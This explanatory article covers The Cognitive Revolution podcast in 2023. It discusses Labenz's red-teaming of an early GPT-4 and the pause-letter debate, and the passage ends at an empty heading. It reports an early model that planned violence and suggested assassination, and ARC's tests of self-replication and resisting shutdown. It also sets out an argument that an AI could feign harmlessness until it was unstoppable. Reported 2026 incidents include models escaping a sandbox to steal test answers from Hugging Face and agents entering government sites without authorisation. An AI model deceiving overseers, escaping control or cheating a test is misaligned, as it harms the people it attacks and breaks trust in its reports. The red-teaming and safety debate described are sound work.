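# The Cognitive Revolution podcast in 2023: GPT-4, the pause letter and the OpenAI board crisis

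## What was the podcast, and what had its host seen in GPT-4?

*The Cognitive Revolution* is an interview podcast about artificial intelligence. Nathan Labenz, a technology entrepreneur, and Erik Torenberg, an investor and podcaster, launched it about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Pod Engine's directory entry dates the first episode to 3 February 2023 and lists the show under the Turpentine podcast network, with 405 episodes up to late November 2026.

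Labenz came to AI through his company, Waymark, which sells software for making short video advertisements. Its users kept saying that the tool was easy to use but that they did not know what to say in their videos. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model (an AI system trained to predict text, which can then answer questions, write and code), offered a possible solution. In the podcast's second episode, *The Upside and Downside Case for AI*, Labenz recounted that he, then chief executive, cancelled board meetings and dropped all other work for six months to focus on it. When the neglected work piled up, he handed his post to a longtime colleague and began working on AI full time.

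The name was his idea. He expected AI to take over much cognitive work, as machines had taken over the work of muscles in the industrial revolution. Torenberg modeled the show on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast that explained the news, put it in context and staged debates. Most episodes are interviews with founders and researchers. In others, the two hosts talk without a guest, and Torenberg asks the questions while Labenz gives the analysis.

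Labenz calls himself an "AI scout", meaning someone who tries, out of curiosity, to keep a coherent picture of the whole field. By late 2023 he thought the job had become too big for one person, as he told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with its own podcast. The Cognitive Revolution entered Apple's top 100 technology podcasts after five episodes, and Wiblin cited a survey of AI developers that ranked it third among podcasts.

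### Two months with an unnamed model

Much of what Labenz said on The Cognitive Revolution in 2023 drew on work he had done before the podcast began. He described that work on 28 March 2023, two weeks after GPT-4's public release, in the episode *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*.

Waymark had been paying OpenAI a couple of thousand dollars a month for an account manager and an engineer's help, and its staff ended up sending OpenAI more feedback than questions. That earned the company a place in a customer preview in late August 2022, the month in which GPT-4 finished training, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. Labenz tested the model, which had a code name, on tasks that earlier models had failed, including writing a Waymark script from instructions alone. He also asked for opening lines for children's stories of exactly seven words each,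 because length matters in a 30-second advertisement. The model did both. Within two days he was telling OpenAI that nobody could overstate the importance of what it had built, and he put his other projects aside for the two months of the programme.

Labenz started as a customer giving feedback and soon moved to the red team, which tested the model by trying to make it behave badly so that OpenAI could learn of its faults. OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts for this work, and its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) names Labenz in the acknowledgements.

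### Replaying real consultations

Language models make things up, and a layman cannot easily tell when they do so in medicine or law. Labenz therefore repeated consultations he had already had with professionals. He told the model in a sentence or two that it was a doctor or an immigration lawyer, presented his problem as he had to the professional, and compared the outcomes.

The dental case impressed Labenz most. Years earlier, an eccentric dentist had stuck a lump of white material to the back of one of his teeth, and a second dentist later ground it off. When Labenz described the lump to GPT-4, it replied that none of the likely explanations sounded like standard practice, and that dentists often harden one of the possible materials with ultraviolet light. He had not mentioned a light, but now remembered one. GPT-4 then recommended the treatment he had received, except that its version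 included a numbing injection, which the second dentist had skipped.

The known outcome strengthens the method because it allows the answers to be checked. Labenz had not supplied the detail about the ultraviolet light, but he could confirm it. He also said that he had not picked out the successes, and that the hard part was finding cases he could judge.

The test also had weaknesses. A patient who already knows the diagnosis tends to mention the relevant symptoms and leave out the misleading ones, so the model may have received a clearer history than doctors usually get. Labenz played the patient and also judged the answers. He ran dozens of scenarios but gave no error rate, and because he was fairly healthy, his past visits included few of the rare, dangerous conditions that doctors are partly valued for catching. Agreement with his dentist shows that the model could match ordinary professional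 advice in ordinary cases, but not how often it would be wrong for other patients.

OpenAI had run the more systematic test, on exams written for people:

| Exam | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bar exam (simulated) | about 90th percentile | about 10th |
| GRE, verbal | about 99th percentile | about 63rd |
| AP Calculus BC | 43rd to 59th percentile | 0 to 7th |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment | 75% | 53% |
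| AP English Literature | 8th to 22nd percentile | 8th to 22nd |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | below 5th percentile | below 5th |

The upper rows support Labenz's impression of a large jump. The last two rows show how uneven the model was in areas his consultations did not cover.

### The program that called itself

GPT-4 could hold about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) in one session, enough for about 45 minutes of speech. Labenz saw this limit on working memory as a possible safety barrier and wondered whether the model could get around it by splitting a task among several sessions.

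With GPT-4's help, he wrote a Python program that sent the model a goal, ran the code it wrote, and sent back any error messages so it could fix them. He explained in the prompt that the model could break a goal into parts and call the same program for each part. Each call opened a new session with its own memory and returned its results to the session that made the call. GPT-4 began delegating at once, mostly in sensible ways, whereas earlier models could do nothing with such a set-up.

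One test question was whether Queen Elizabeth was alive. She had died on 8 September 2022, and the model's training data stopped about a year before that. The run went as follows:

1. The prompt stated the current date and the end date of the training data, so the model planned to look the answer up.
2. The program queried Google, using a key that Labenz had supplied, and received a list of links.
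3. The model wrote code to download a page from the list. At this point the program usually had the right answer in hand.
4. Three levels down, the code tested whether the page's main headline contained a specific phrase, "Queen Elizabeth dies". The phrase was absent, and the test returned "no".
5. The levels above took "no" to mean that she had not died, and the program reported that she was still queen.

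The error arose at the fourth step. Finding the phrase would have been good evidence of her death, but its absence showed only that the headline used other words. The test reduced a whole news page to a single "no", so the levels above received no information that could have revealed the mistake.

Labenz had added a step to catch this sort of failure, in which the model reviewed the original request, the code and the output. It approved the result because the output answered the question, the code looked reasonable and a lower level had returned "no". Those points were all true, but they didn't establish whether the queen was alive or the headline test had missed an obituary because it was worded differently. A useful check would have looked at the page again. Labenz tried warning the model in the prompt that it was overconfident about the layout of websites, which helped a little, but he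 never solved the problem. OpenAI lists the same weakness among GPT-4's limitations, saying that it can be confidently wrong and fail to double-check its work.

According to OpenAI, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, also put GPT-4 in a loop where it could run code and delegate tasks to copies of itself. ARC tested whether such a program could earn money, copy itself and resist shutdown on the open internet, and found it ineffective. The result is preliminary because ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and never had the final version, which was better at some of the relevant skills.

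### Trained to please

The model would help with anything, which alarmed Labenz more than its ability to handle the tasks he delegated. It discussed plans for mass violence over many rounds and wrote hateful text and attack software on request. In one conversation, he posed as a man worried about the pace of AI, and within a few exchanges the model's suggestions moved from public advocacy to assassination. When he went back to older models, they also answered such requests, but their answers were too shallow to be useful.

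His explanation is the training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. In OpenAI's description, the model first learns to predict text and then to imitate sample answers written by people. Next, people rank several answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The reward model gives each answer *y* to a request *x* a score *r(x, y)*, and further training adjusts the language model to raise its expected score.

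That score doesn't distinguish a recipe from a plan of attack unless the people ranking the answers do. If they reward only how well an answer satisfies the request, the model learns to satisfy all requests, including harmful ones. Labenz called the result "purely helpful" when he described it again on 80,000 Hours. He was inferring the training method from the model's behaviour, because OpenAI told its testers nothing about the training. But OpenAI gives a compatible explanation, which is that undesired behaviour can arise where the instructions to the people rating the answers were underspecified.

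OpenAI calls this version GPT-4-early and confirms that it had only minimal safety training and produced the kinds of material Labenz described. But Labenz said that the model showed "no hesitation, no refusal", whereas OpenAI found that it tended to refuse innocuous requests. In one example from the technical report, an early version would not say where to buy cheap cigarettes. Labenz saw three or four versions in two months, so the two accounts may partly concern different versions. Even so, "would do anything" is too strong as a general description.

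The other difference concerns RLHF. Labenz thought a model with naive RLHF might be worse than one without it, because harmful material is harder to draw out of a raw text predictor. OpenAI's red teamers did find the raw model hard to use for that purpose, but OpenAI also states that RLHF makes its models significantly safer. Both claims can be true, since the effect depends on what the raters reward. For the public version, OpenAI added a classifier that applied written rules, rewarding refusals of harmful requests and penalising refusals of harmless ones. By OpenAI's own measure, GPT-4 then answered forbidden requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5, although users could still get past the safeguards.

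Labenz concluded more broadly that making a model capable and making it safe are separate jobs, and that the first does not require the second. OpenAI provides better evidence for this than he had, since GPT-4 scored equally well on average on multiple-choice exams before and after RLHF.

### Servants before scientists

He summed up the model as "human-level, but not human-like". It could handle routine matters as well as a professional, but the early version had none of the ordinary decency people expect of a person.

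He nevertheless thought it safe to release, because its power was limited. He later said on 80,000 Hours that it might help somebody do something terrible, but nothing on the scale of a catastrophe. ARC's result partly supports this, but ARC was studying whether a model might seize power on its own. The interview in *Crash Testing GPT-4* with Beth Barnes, who led ARC's tests, separates that question from misuse by people. OpenAI's published findings on misuse were mixed. GPT-4 sometimes saved red teamers hours of research into dangerous weapons, but its answers were often too vague or inaccurate to act on, and the testers could not get it to engineer new biochemical substances.

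The argument that a model is safe because it is weak also stops holding when a more capable model arrives. Labenz pressed OpenAI on this point but got no details of its plans. On The Cognitive Revolution he still praised the company for holding back a finished product for six months to work on safety. He waited until a later episode to tell how he had gone to a member of OpenAI's board and lost his place on the red team.

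Labenz wanted a halt to scaling, in the same month that the open letter asked for a six-month pause. He called it a "Goldilocks moment" because the models were strong enough to give everyone cheap expert advice but too weak to escape control. He argued that nobody could reliably look inside the models or tell whether one was deceiving its users, and that larger models' abilities were unpredictable. OpenAI had made some progress with prediction by fitting a curve, *L(C) = aCᵇ + c*, to small models, where *C* is the total computation used in training and *L* is the model's error in predicting text. Using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final error. Labenz objected that this error can't be used to predict which tasks a model will master. OpenAI did forecast GPT-4's success rate on most of a set of programming problems, but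 it conceded that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one reasoning task, for example, performance had declined as models grew larger, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Labenz summed up his advice as "let's enjoy our AI servants before we try for AI scientists". An AI servant does work that people already understand and have documented, while an AI scientist discovers things no human knows, and developers could copy it without limit. GPT-4 was plainly a servant, and in late 2023 Labenz still saw almost no "eureka moments" from language models.

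That description no longer holds. In 2026 AI models proved major open problems in mathematics, so developers now have AI scientists in at least that field. Labenz's condition was that developers should first be able to detect deception and understand what goes on inside the models, and a mathematical proof is no evidence that they can. The 2026 notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Success without Dignity?* describe him as convinced that the singularity, a runaway acceleration of technical progress, is near. They also describe him as slightly more optimistic about "robustly good AI", with his hopes resting on several layers of safeguards.

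## What case did the show make for and against a pause?

Like Labenz, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, wanted a halt to scaling. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, FLI called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Other AI research could continue. FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outsiders to audit. Developers would also help lawmakers set up regulators, track large stocks of computing power and settle who is liable for harm.

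FLI justified the timing by quoting OpenAI's statement on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. OpenAI had written there that at some point the leading developers might need to agree to limit the growth of the computation they use to train new models. FLI replied, "We agree. That point is now." Labenz mistakenly told listeners that the OpenAI passage came from the GPT-4 technical report.

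On 31 March, he also put the number of signatures at more than 50,000. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* gave a figure of more than 1,800 the same day. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) now publishes a total of 31,810. It publishes a signature only after an email check, spam and duplicate filters and a review by its vetting team, so 50,000 was probably the number of submissions before vetting. Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reports that FLI confirmed that two signatures on the early list, those of Bill Gates and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were fake.

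### One supporter and two sceptics

In the 31 March episode, *AI open letter debate, pausers + what scares us*, Labenz and Torenberg discussed the letter with Anton Troynikov of Chroma, a database for AI applications, and Flo Crivello of Lindy, an AI assistant. Only Labenz supported the letter.

Troynikov did not see who would benefit from a six-month pause. People who expect AI to destroy humanity would still expect it afterwards, he argued, and everyone else would gain only some time to catch up on research. He said the least charitable reading was that dominant organisations were using safety as a shield to cement their position, though he allowed that the convenient timing might be a coincidence. The letter's terms don't fit that suspicion well, because a ban on training anything stronger than GPT-4 would restrict the leader while letting its rivals catch up. Labenz thought that perhaps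 five organisations could train a larger model within six months, and that OpenAI would still be ahead at the end of that period.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known AI pessimist, was a researcher who had warned about AI for some 20 years. He wrote in TIME that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but that he had not signed the letter because FLI asked for too little.

Crivello, who leaned optimistic, thought people were dismissing Yudkowsky's argument without understanding it, so he explained it. The argument rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will share certain sub-goals. Whatever an agent wants, it is more likely to get it if it keeps running, gathers resources and stops anyone from changing its goals. People can switch an AI system off or retrain it, so a superintelligent system would have reason to treat them as a threat. It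 could pass for an ordinary chatbot while it prepared, and act only once nobody could stop it.

Troynikov answered that intelligence alone does not give a machine control of the physical world. A data centre needs electricity, cooling water and constant maintenance, all of which people can withhold, and a long secret plan can fail at many points. Crivello replied that robots already exist and lack only good software. Troynikov thought this was far too simple, because modern industry depends on tools ranging from oil refineries to electron microscopes.

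An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 gave each side some support. Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that two of the company's models used an unknown software flaw to escape a closed test environment and reach the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and stole the answers to the test they were taking. The models took access that nobody had given them because it served their task, as instrumental convergence predicts. But Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, and OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model involved, so people could still shut a model down, as Troynikov was counting on.

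Crivello put the risk of existential catastrophe at 5 or 10%. Later in the debate, he compared building the first AGI to firing a gun with one bullet and a thousand chambers, a risk of 0.1%, and hoped that this first system would prevent anyone from building a dangerous one afterwards. The two estimates conflict because, if the first AGI worked as he hoped, humanity would take the 0.1% risk only once. To reach a total risk of 5%, humanity would have to take it about 50 times, which could happen only if the first AGI failed to prevent later dangerous ones.

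### Who carries the burden of proof?

Labenz's first argument for the letter was that people had done little with GPT-4 so far. Hardly any patients had consulted an AI doctor, and businesses could not yet fine-tune the model, so society could spend six months putting it to use and lose little. He also argued that control lagged behind capability. Some of the harmful requests he had reported as a red teamer still worked, word for word, on the public version. Crivello complained that 20 years of safety research had produced no breakthrough, and Labenz replied that researchers had only just acquired the systems they needed to study.

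He told Crivello that anyone who saw a 5 to 10% risk should sign. But the case for signing also depends on how much a pause would reduce that risk, and Crivello thought a pause might increase it. He argued that chip makers would keep producing faster hardware, so when training resumed, labs could jump straight to the level they would have reached anyway, with no intermediate models to learn from. He also expected the pause to last beyond its term, like airport security measures after a terrorist attack, until some less careful lab built the first AGI. Troynikov added that the labs willing to stop would be the ones that cared about safety, which would leave the newest systems to those that did not.

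Near the end, Torenberg asked whether the risks were lopsided. His guests thought a six-month pause could achieve very little, while the precedent or a rival's progress could do lasting harm. Labenz cited "radical uncertainty". Torenberg pointed out that everyone was uncertain, and asked whether the default should then be to stop or continue.

Labenz answered by imagining that he ran a leading lab and had to choose whether to train a model with 10, 100 or 1,000 times GPT-4's compute. He said he would wait, and that after six months he would most likely decide to wait again. This is consistent as one person's caution, but he in effect conceded Crivello's prediction that a short pause would become a longer one. Labenz also acknowledged that waiting would mean losing some benefits.

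The disagreement then narrowed. Crivello said that in the same position he would want to see a roadmap from his safety team, and Troynikov said that with a roadmap he could probably wait six months for GPT-5. Their demand for a roadmap was fair. FLI had listed tasks for the pause, but its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) admitted that the work would take longer than six months. The FAQs also assured readers that six months was too short for other countries to catch up.

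Labenz ended by insisting that he wanted a voluntary pause with no government involvement. On that point his position was milder than FLI's published proposal, which called for a government moratorium if the labs refused.

### Why six months

Four weeks after GPT-4's release, Labenz put Troynikov's question to Jaan Tallinn, one of the people behind the letter. Tallinn co-founded both Skype and FLI, and had invested in some of the leading labs, including DeepMind and Anthropic, to gain a voice inside them. FLI's own podcast reissued the interview as *Jaan Tallinn on Pausing Giant AI Experiments*. In it, Tallinn said the letter began with a call among FLI's people on 21 March, the day before the letter's date. FLI's staff put speed ahead of polish in writing it, and consulted outside experts, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

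Tallinn wanted to create common knowledge among the many people who were worried, including some inside the labs, so that each would know the others were worried too. Lab leaders had also said that they might have to slow down one day, but they had never said when.

The six-month figure went in and out of the letter's drafts. It stayed because any pause would prove that labs can pause. A short request would also be more useful than an open-ended one even if it failed, because labs that refused an indefinite pause could say they would have accepted six months.

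This is a better reply to Troynikov than Labenz's, because it does not depend on what researchers might discover by the autumn. It also supports Crivello's worry, since Tallinn wanted the pause largely for the precedent it would set. When Labenz asked what would make him comfortable ending it, Tallinn mentioned research into the models' inner workings and tests at each stage of training. He named no standard that a lab could meet, and said the big question was how much risk people were willing to take.

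Tallinn said China did not seem to be racing as hard as the American labs were racing one another. He also thought the Chinese authorities were less willing to let a company release a chatbot it could not control. Labenz had made a similar argument in the debate, citing Beijing's crackdowns on video games and private tutoring. Tallinn limited his answer to the near term. Over two years or more, he expected the world to need international agreements on computing power, like those on nuclear material. Large training runs use so much energy that governments can detect them, as they can detect uranium enrichment.

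Labenz then raised a leaked fundraising document from Anthropic. According to press reports, the company planned to raise about $5 billion and spend $1 billion on training a single model, and warned that firms that fell behind in 2025 and 2026 might never catch up. Labenz thought this did not sound like a company about to pause. Tallinn, an investor with an observer's seat on Anthropic's board, would not say whether the report was accurate. He said that if it was, it was strong evidence of a race among American companies, and "that is going to get us killed".

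He still gave a sympathetic account of Anthropic's argument that useful safety research requires the most capable models. He called this a genuine dilemma because training each new model carries its own risk. In his experience, Anthropic had a much stronger safety culture than DeepMind, but he did not think that justified taking the risk.

### Tallinn's arithmetic

Tallinn estimated that each tenfold increase in training compute carried a 1 to 50% risk of a disaster that ends all life. He used the geometric mean, about 7%, as a single figure. He thought labs could manage five or six more such increases before they ran out of computing power, and that by then "we are like more likely dead than not".

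The conclusion does not follow from the 7%. If each increase carries the same risk *p*, given that humanity has survived the earlier ones, the chance of a disaster during *n* increases is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Risk per tenfold increase | After five | After six |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (Tallinn's lower bound) | 5% | 6% |
| 7% (geometric mean) | 30% | 35% |
| 11% | 44% | 50% |
| 25.5% (arithmetic mean) | 77% | 83% |
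| 50% (Tallinn's upper bound) | 97% | 98% |

At a constant 7% risk, death becomes more likely than survival only at the tenth increase. For that to happen within six increases, each one has to carry a risk of about 11%. Tallinn may have assumed that the danger grows with each generation, which would be reasonable, but he did not say so. His conclusion would also hold with the ordinary average of his two bounds, 25.5%. The answer therefore depends heavily on which average he chose in the middle of a conversation.

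More important, the range is Tallinn's judgement, which he did not derive from data or a model. Asked whether humanity had just survived a 7% risk with GPT-4, he said he wanted to answer no, but beforehand he could not reasonably have put the risk below 1%. Experience can hardly correct such an estimate, because even if each increase carried a 7% risk, humanity would survive five of them about 70% of the time. Labenz was franker about his own figure of roughly 10%, which he had described in the debate as a gut number and "more like a mood".

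### From the extinction statement to November

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Its stated purpose was to create common knowledge among experts, much as Tallinn had hoped to do with the pause letter. The statement was far easier for the labs to support because it did not call for any work to stop. Altman, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it.

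Labenz drew on this consensus in his November 2023 essay, *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* Without naming the statement, he noted that founders and chief scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, Inflection and Stability all thought AI might threaten civilisation. People from all five companies had signed it. The consensus is good evidence that insiders shared the fear, but it supports a pause less strongly, since most of the same leaders had gone on building AI.

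In the same essay he described himself as "an adoption accelerationist and a hyper-scaling pauser". He wanted people to use GPT-4 as widely as possible, but he wanted labs to hold off on a model 100 times bigger until researchers could demonstrate, and ideally prove, that the models were reliable. He also admitted that OpenAI's case that very powerful AI was inevitable had become more compelling, because so many lines of research were succeeding at once.

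### Later calls to slow down

In April, Tallinn had put the chance of a pause in double digits, but none of the leading labs announced one in 2023. When the six months ran out, FLI appealed to lawmakers in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023). By November, Altman had acknowledged that OpenAI was working on GPT-5.

The Future of Life Institute dropped the time limit in its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and the public strongly supports it. The institute counts 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter has. Tallinn's earlier reasoning counts against asking for an indefinite ban, since a lab can refuse one and still claim that it would accept a short pause.

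Lab employees made a more cautious request in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. "Pacing the Frontier", a letter signed by 1,224 of them, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers did not ask for a slowdown now, for the same reason Crivello and Troynikov had given against the 2023 letter, that anyone who stops alone loses out to competitors. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, accused them of playing down the danger.

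OpenAI later did pause on its own, first halting its frontier training in August 2026, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). In September, it paused the training of its most advanced models after its AI agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* called this the second such pause in three months. The company said it would resume only when it was confident of having additional safeguards, Beaumont wrote in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Labenz had argued in 2023 that a lab's leaders could simply decide to wait. OpenAI's leaders did so, but only after its models had broken into other people's systems. Crivello had feared that a pause would become permanent, but the August pause did not, since OpenAI must have resumed some training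 to pause it again.

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want the labs to agree on those limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability, as Constantin explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The sentence FLI quoted in 2023 was about the growth of training compute, which outsiders can estimate from chips and electricity. A limit on capability relative to people is closer to what worried Labenz and Tallinn, but the labs would have to agree on how to measure that capability.

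## What did founders and researchers say about open weights and understanding models?

In the month when FLI asked the labs to pause, hobbyists were already modifying LLaMA, a capable language model from Meta, on their own computers. Meta had announced it on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. It published the code but shared the weights only with approved researchers. Somebody leaked them within about a week, which in practice made LLaMA an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

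A Google employee described what followed in an internal memo, which also leaked. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* and said they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) identified the memo's author as Luke Sernau, a Google engineer. Neither he nor Google's parent company answered Fortune's request for comment.

According to Sernau's timeline, a programmer had LLaMA running on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, by 12 March. The next day Stanford released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, and another programmer's code did the same training within hours on a single graphics card. A week later, several universities built Vicuna, a LLaMA-based chatbot that cost $300 to train.

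Much of this depended on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way to fine-tune a model by training far fewer numbers. A layer's weights form a matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all *dk* numbers. LoRA keeps *W* fixed and adds a trained correction *BA*, giving *W′ = W + BA*, where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. If *d* and *k* are both 4,096 and *r* is 8, the programmer trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. People can also share the correction without sharing Meta's weights.

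Sernau concluded that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, a lasting advantage that protects a company from competitors. He argued that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good, and that cheap improvements to small models would accumulate faster than a large company could retrain a giant one. He wanted Google to publish the weights of some small models. He thought Meta was the one clear winner because outsiders were improving its architecture for free.

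His evidence that free models were about as good was weak. He reported that more than half the time, people either preferred Koala, a Berkeley model, to ChatGPT or had no preference, which counts every tie in Koala's favour. Vicuna's evaluation used GPT-4 as the judge, and he himself called it suspect.

### Nine moats

Labenz replied with a list of nine moats that protected OpenAI, which he set out on Twitter, in the show's newsletter and in an episode of 1 June. Labenz and Torenberg, in *Where Are the Moats in AI?*, went through them in this order:

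| Moat | Labenz's reasoning |
|---|---|
| 1. GPT-3.5 Turbo | It offered the best value on the market, at $2 per million tokens. |
| 2. Brand and trust | A manager who bought from OpenAI could say he had chosen the industry standard. |
| 3. Feedback loop | Nobody else had as much usage data as ChatGPT provided. |
| 4. Pricing power | A rival at the same price would earn $200,000 from 100 billion tokens, about one employee's salary. |
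| 5. Cloud computing | Microsoft supplied it, at a time when even Google seemed to be rationing. |
| 6. GPT-4 itself | OpenAI could use it to clean data and study other models. |
| 7. Team | A few hundred people were outdoing Microsoft's researchers. |
| 8. Distribution | Customers included Morgan Stanley, Shopify and Zoom. |
| 9. Network effects | Developers built their tools for OpenAI's models first. |

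The first and fourth items on the list both come down to a low price, so the list makes fewer separate points than its length suggests. Labenz also exaggerated the price difference. He said Turbo was 50 or 60 times cheaper than GPT-4, but by the prices he quoted it was about 20 times cheaper. He ranked network effects last because a developer could switch to Claude, Anthropic's model, by changing a line or so of code.

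Computing power was a stronger argument against Sernau. Labenz said that a customer with a trillion tokens of text could train a model of GPT-3's quality from scratch for under $500,000, while GPT-4 was rumoured to have cost $100 million. He thought open models were 18 months to two years behind OpenAI. He also cited a leaderboard based on users' blind comparisons of two models' answers, where GPT-4, two versions of Claude and GPT-3.5 Turbo held the top four places.

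Other readers of the memo also thought Sernau had overstated his case. Hazy Research (2023), a Stanford laboratory whose own work had helped the open models, thought the technical moats were eroding but the business and resource moats were not. Interconnects' *Unfortunately, OpenAI and Google have moats* argues that the advantage lies in users' data and habits, and that the models themselves are not a moat. That supports Labenz's third item and counts against his sixth.

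In November, Labenz gave more evidence on 80,000 Hours. OpenAI's revenue had grown 50 to 60 times, from $25 or $30 million in 2022 to an annual rate of about $1.5 billion, based on its latest revenue. In his essay for The Cognitive Revolution that month, he put the increase at "nearly 100X". Growth on this scale shows demand, but not that OpenAI could keep its customers from moving to rivals later, and Labenz acknowledged that nearly everyone in the market was growing. The company was also spending heavily. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, cited a report that OpenAI had lost $540 million in 2022.

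His second piece of evidence was a comparison of scores on MMLU, a set of university-level exam questions across many subjects. GPT-4 scored about 87%, while the next best models scored around 80% or just under. GPT-4 had finished training 15 months earlier.

Labenz also said that many open models had learned from GPT-4's answers. Waymark used the same technique to improve smaller models, spending a few dollars or tens of dollars on the examples. The imitators depended on OpenAI, but they could narrow its lead for little money. OpenAI's terms forbade training competing models this way. Labenz doubted that the ban could last, since OpenAI had itself trained on the writing of people who never agreed to it. With GPT-4, OpenAI also stopped returning the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which had made GPT-3 easier to study and copy.

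### The charge of regulatory capture

Labenz thought the memo did the most damage in politics. Altman was asking for government oversight of the most powerful models. To anyone who believed that OpenAI had no moat, this looked like an attempt to gain one through regulation. One startup founder told Labenz it was "a naked attempt at regulatory capture", meaning that OpenAI was trying to shape the rules to suit itself.

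Labenz replied that a company so far ahead did not need such help. Altman had proposed rules only for the largest training runs and wanted to leave startups, researchers and open-source developers alone. The White House's October 2023 executive order set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations of training compute, above which developers only had to inform the government. Labenz expected perhaps ten companies to reach that level within a year or two. Wiblin also doubted that Altman's warnings were a sales pitch, because Altman had been writing about the dangers of superintelligence since 2016.

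But the leading company still has a motive to favour regulation, because it gains most from rules that keep competitors behind, and a fixed cost is the smallest burden for the largest firm. A $10 million safety audit, for example, would have taken at least a third of OpenAI's 2022 revenue but less than 1% of its 2023 run rate. The charge can be true even if executives sincerely fear their technology, because they can still favour the rules that their own company would find easiest to meet.

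Critics could use several of Labenz's points from his June conversation with Torenberg. Labenz discussed draft Chinese training-data standards that seemed impossible to meet, and noted that a company with a cloud and GPT-4 could clean a web-sized dataset when outsiders could not. He also guessed that the leading labs would talk behind the scenes and release new models at about the same time, so that Microsoft and Google need not "battle to the death". He welcomed this as a way to avoid a race, but it would also protect the companies involved from competition, which the critics suspected they wanted.

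Torenberg sensibly suggested asking whether the labs were acting any differently from companies in a race. Labenz had the stronger argument about the rule the White House actually issued, because reporting costs little and the duty applied to OpenAI before it applied to any small competitor. The critics' case is stronger against licences or compulsory audits, which a small developer would struggle to afford.

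### Why own a model?

On 16 June the show's guests were Jonathan Frankle, chief scientist of MosaicML, and Abhi Venigalla, a research scientist there. MosaicML trained language models that its customers could keep, so that they did not have to rely on OpenAI. Frankle and Venigalla discussed who wanted such models and why, as well as a story-writing model with room for more than 65,000 tokens, about eight times as many as GPT-4 could then hold. The podcast directory Metacast lists the episode as *Your Model, Your Weights*.

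Labenz had said that a company might leave OpenAI to gain control, fine-tune a model for a narrow task, or keep its data in-house. He thought cost was usually a poor reason. He advised Athena, a company that supplies assistants, where GPT-4 could turn the transcript of a client call into a profile for about 25 cents. The same job had taken a person four hours, and nobody there would accept a worse profile to save a few pennies.

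Jasper, which sells software for writing marketing copy, had been an OpenAI customer from the beginning and now appeared on MosaicML's homepage. Labenz guessed that Jasper's users generated many drafts and kept few, so each useful one cost far more than the listed price. Demand for MosaicML's services was so strong that Frankle and Venigalla told him new customers should hurry. By the start of July, MosaicML had sold itself for $1.3 billion.

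By late November Labenz had moved somewhat closer to their position. OpenAI's leadership crisis had led Waymark to discuss whether it needed a backup. He had previously thought an open model wasn't worth the trouble, but fine-tuning one now took about 100 examples and a few dollars, and hosting it had become easier.

Latent Space reported that Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, had repeatedly said that "Closed models will always outperform open models", although he had more reason than most to endorse the memo because his company gave away its image generator. His prediction is reasonable, since a closed developer can use whatever open developers publish and keep its own improvements private. If he is right, the case for openness rests on control and wide access, and MosaicML's customers were paying for control. On 13 June Mostaque joined Sam Lessin of Slow Ventures on the show to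 discuss whether AI was a good investment for venture capital, including its prospects in software, entertainment and heavily regulated industries.

### Reading what the weights do

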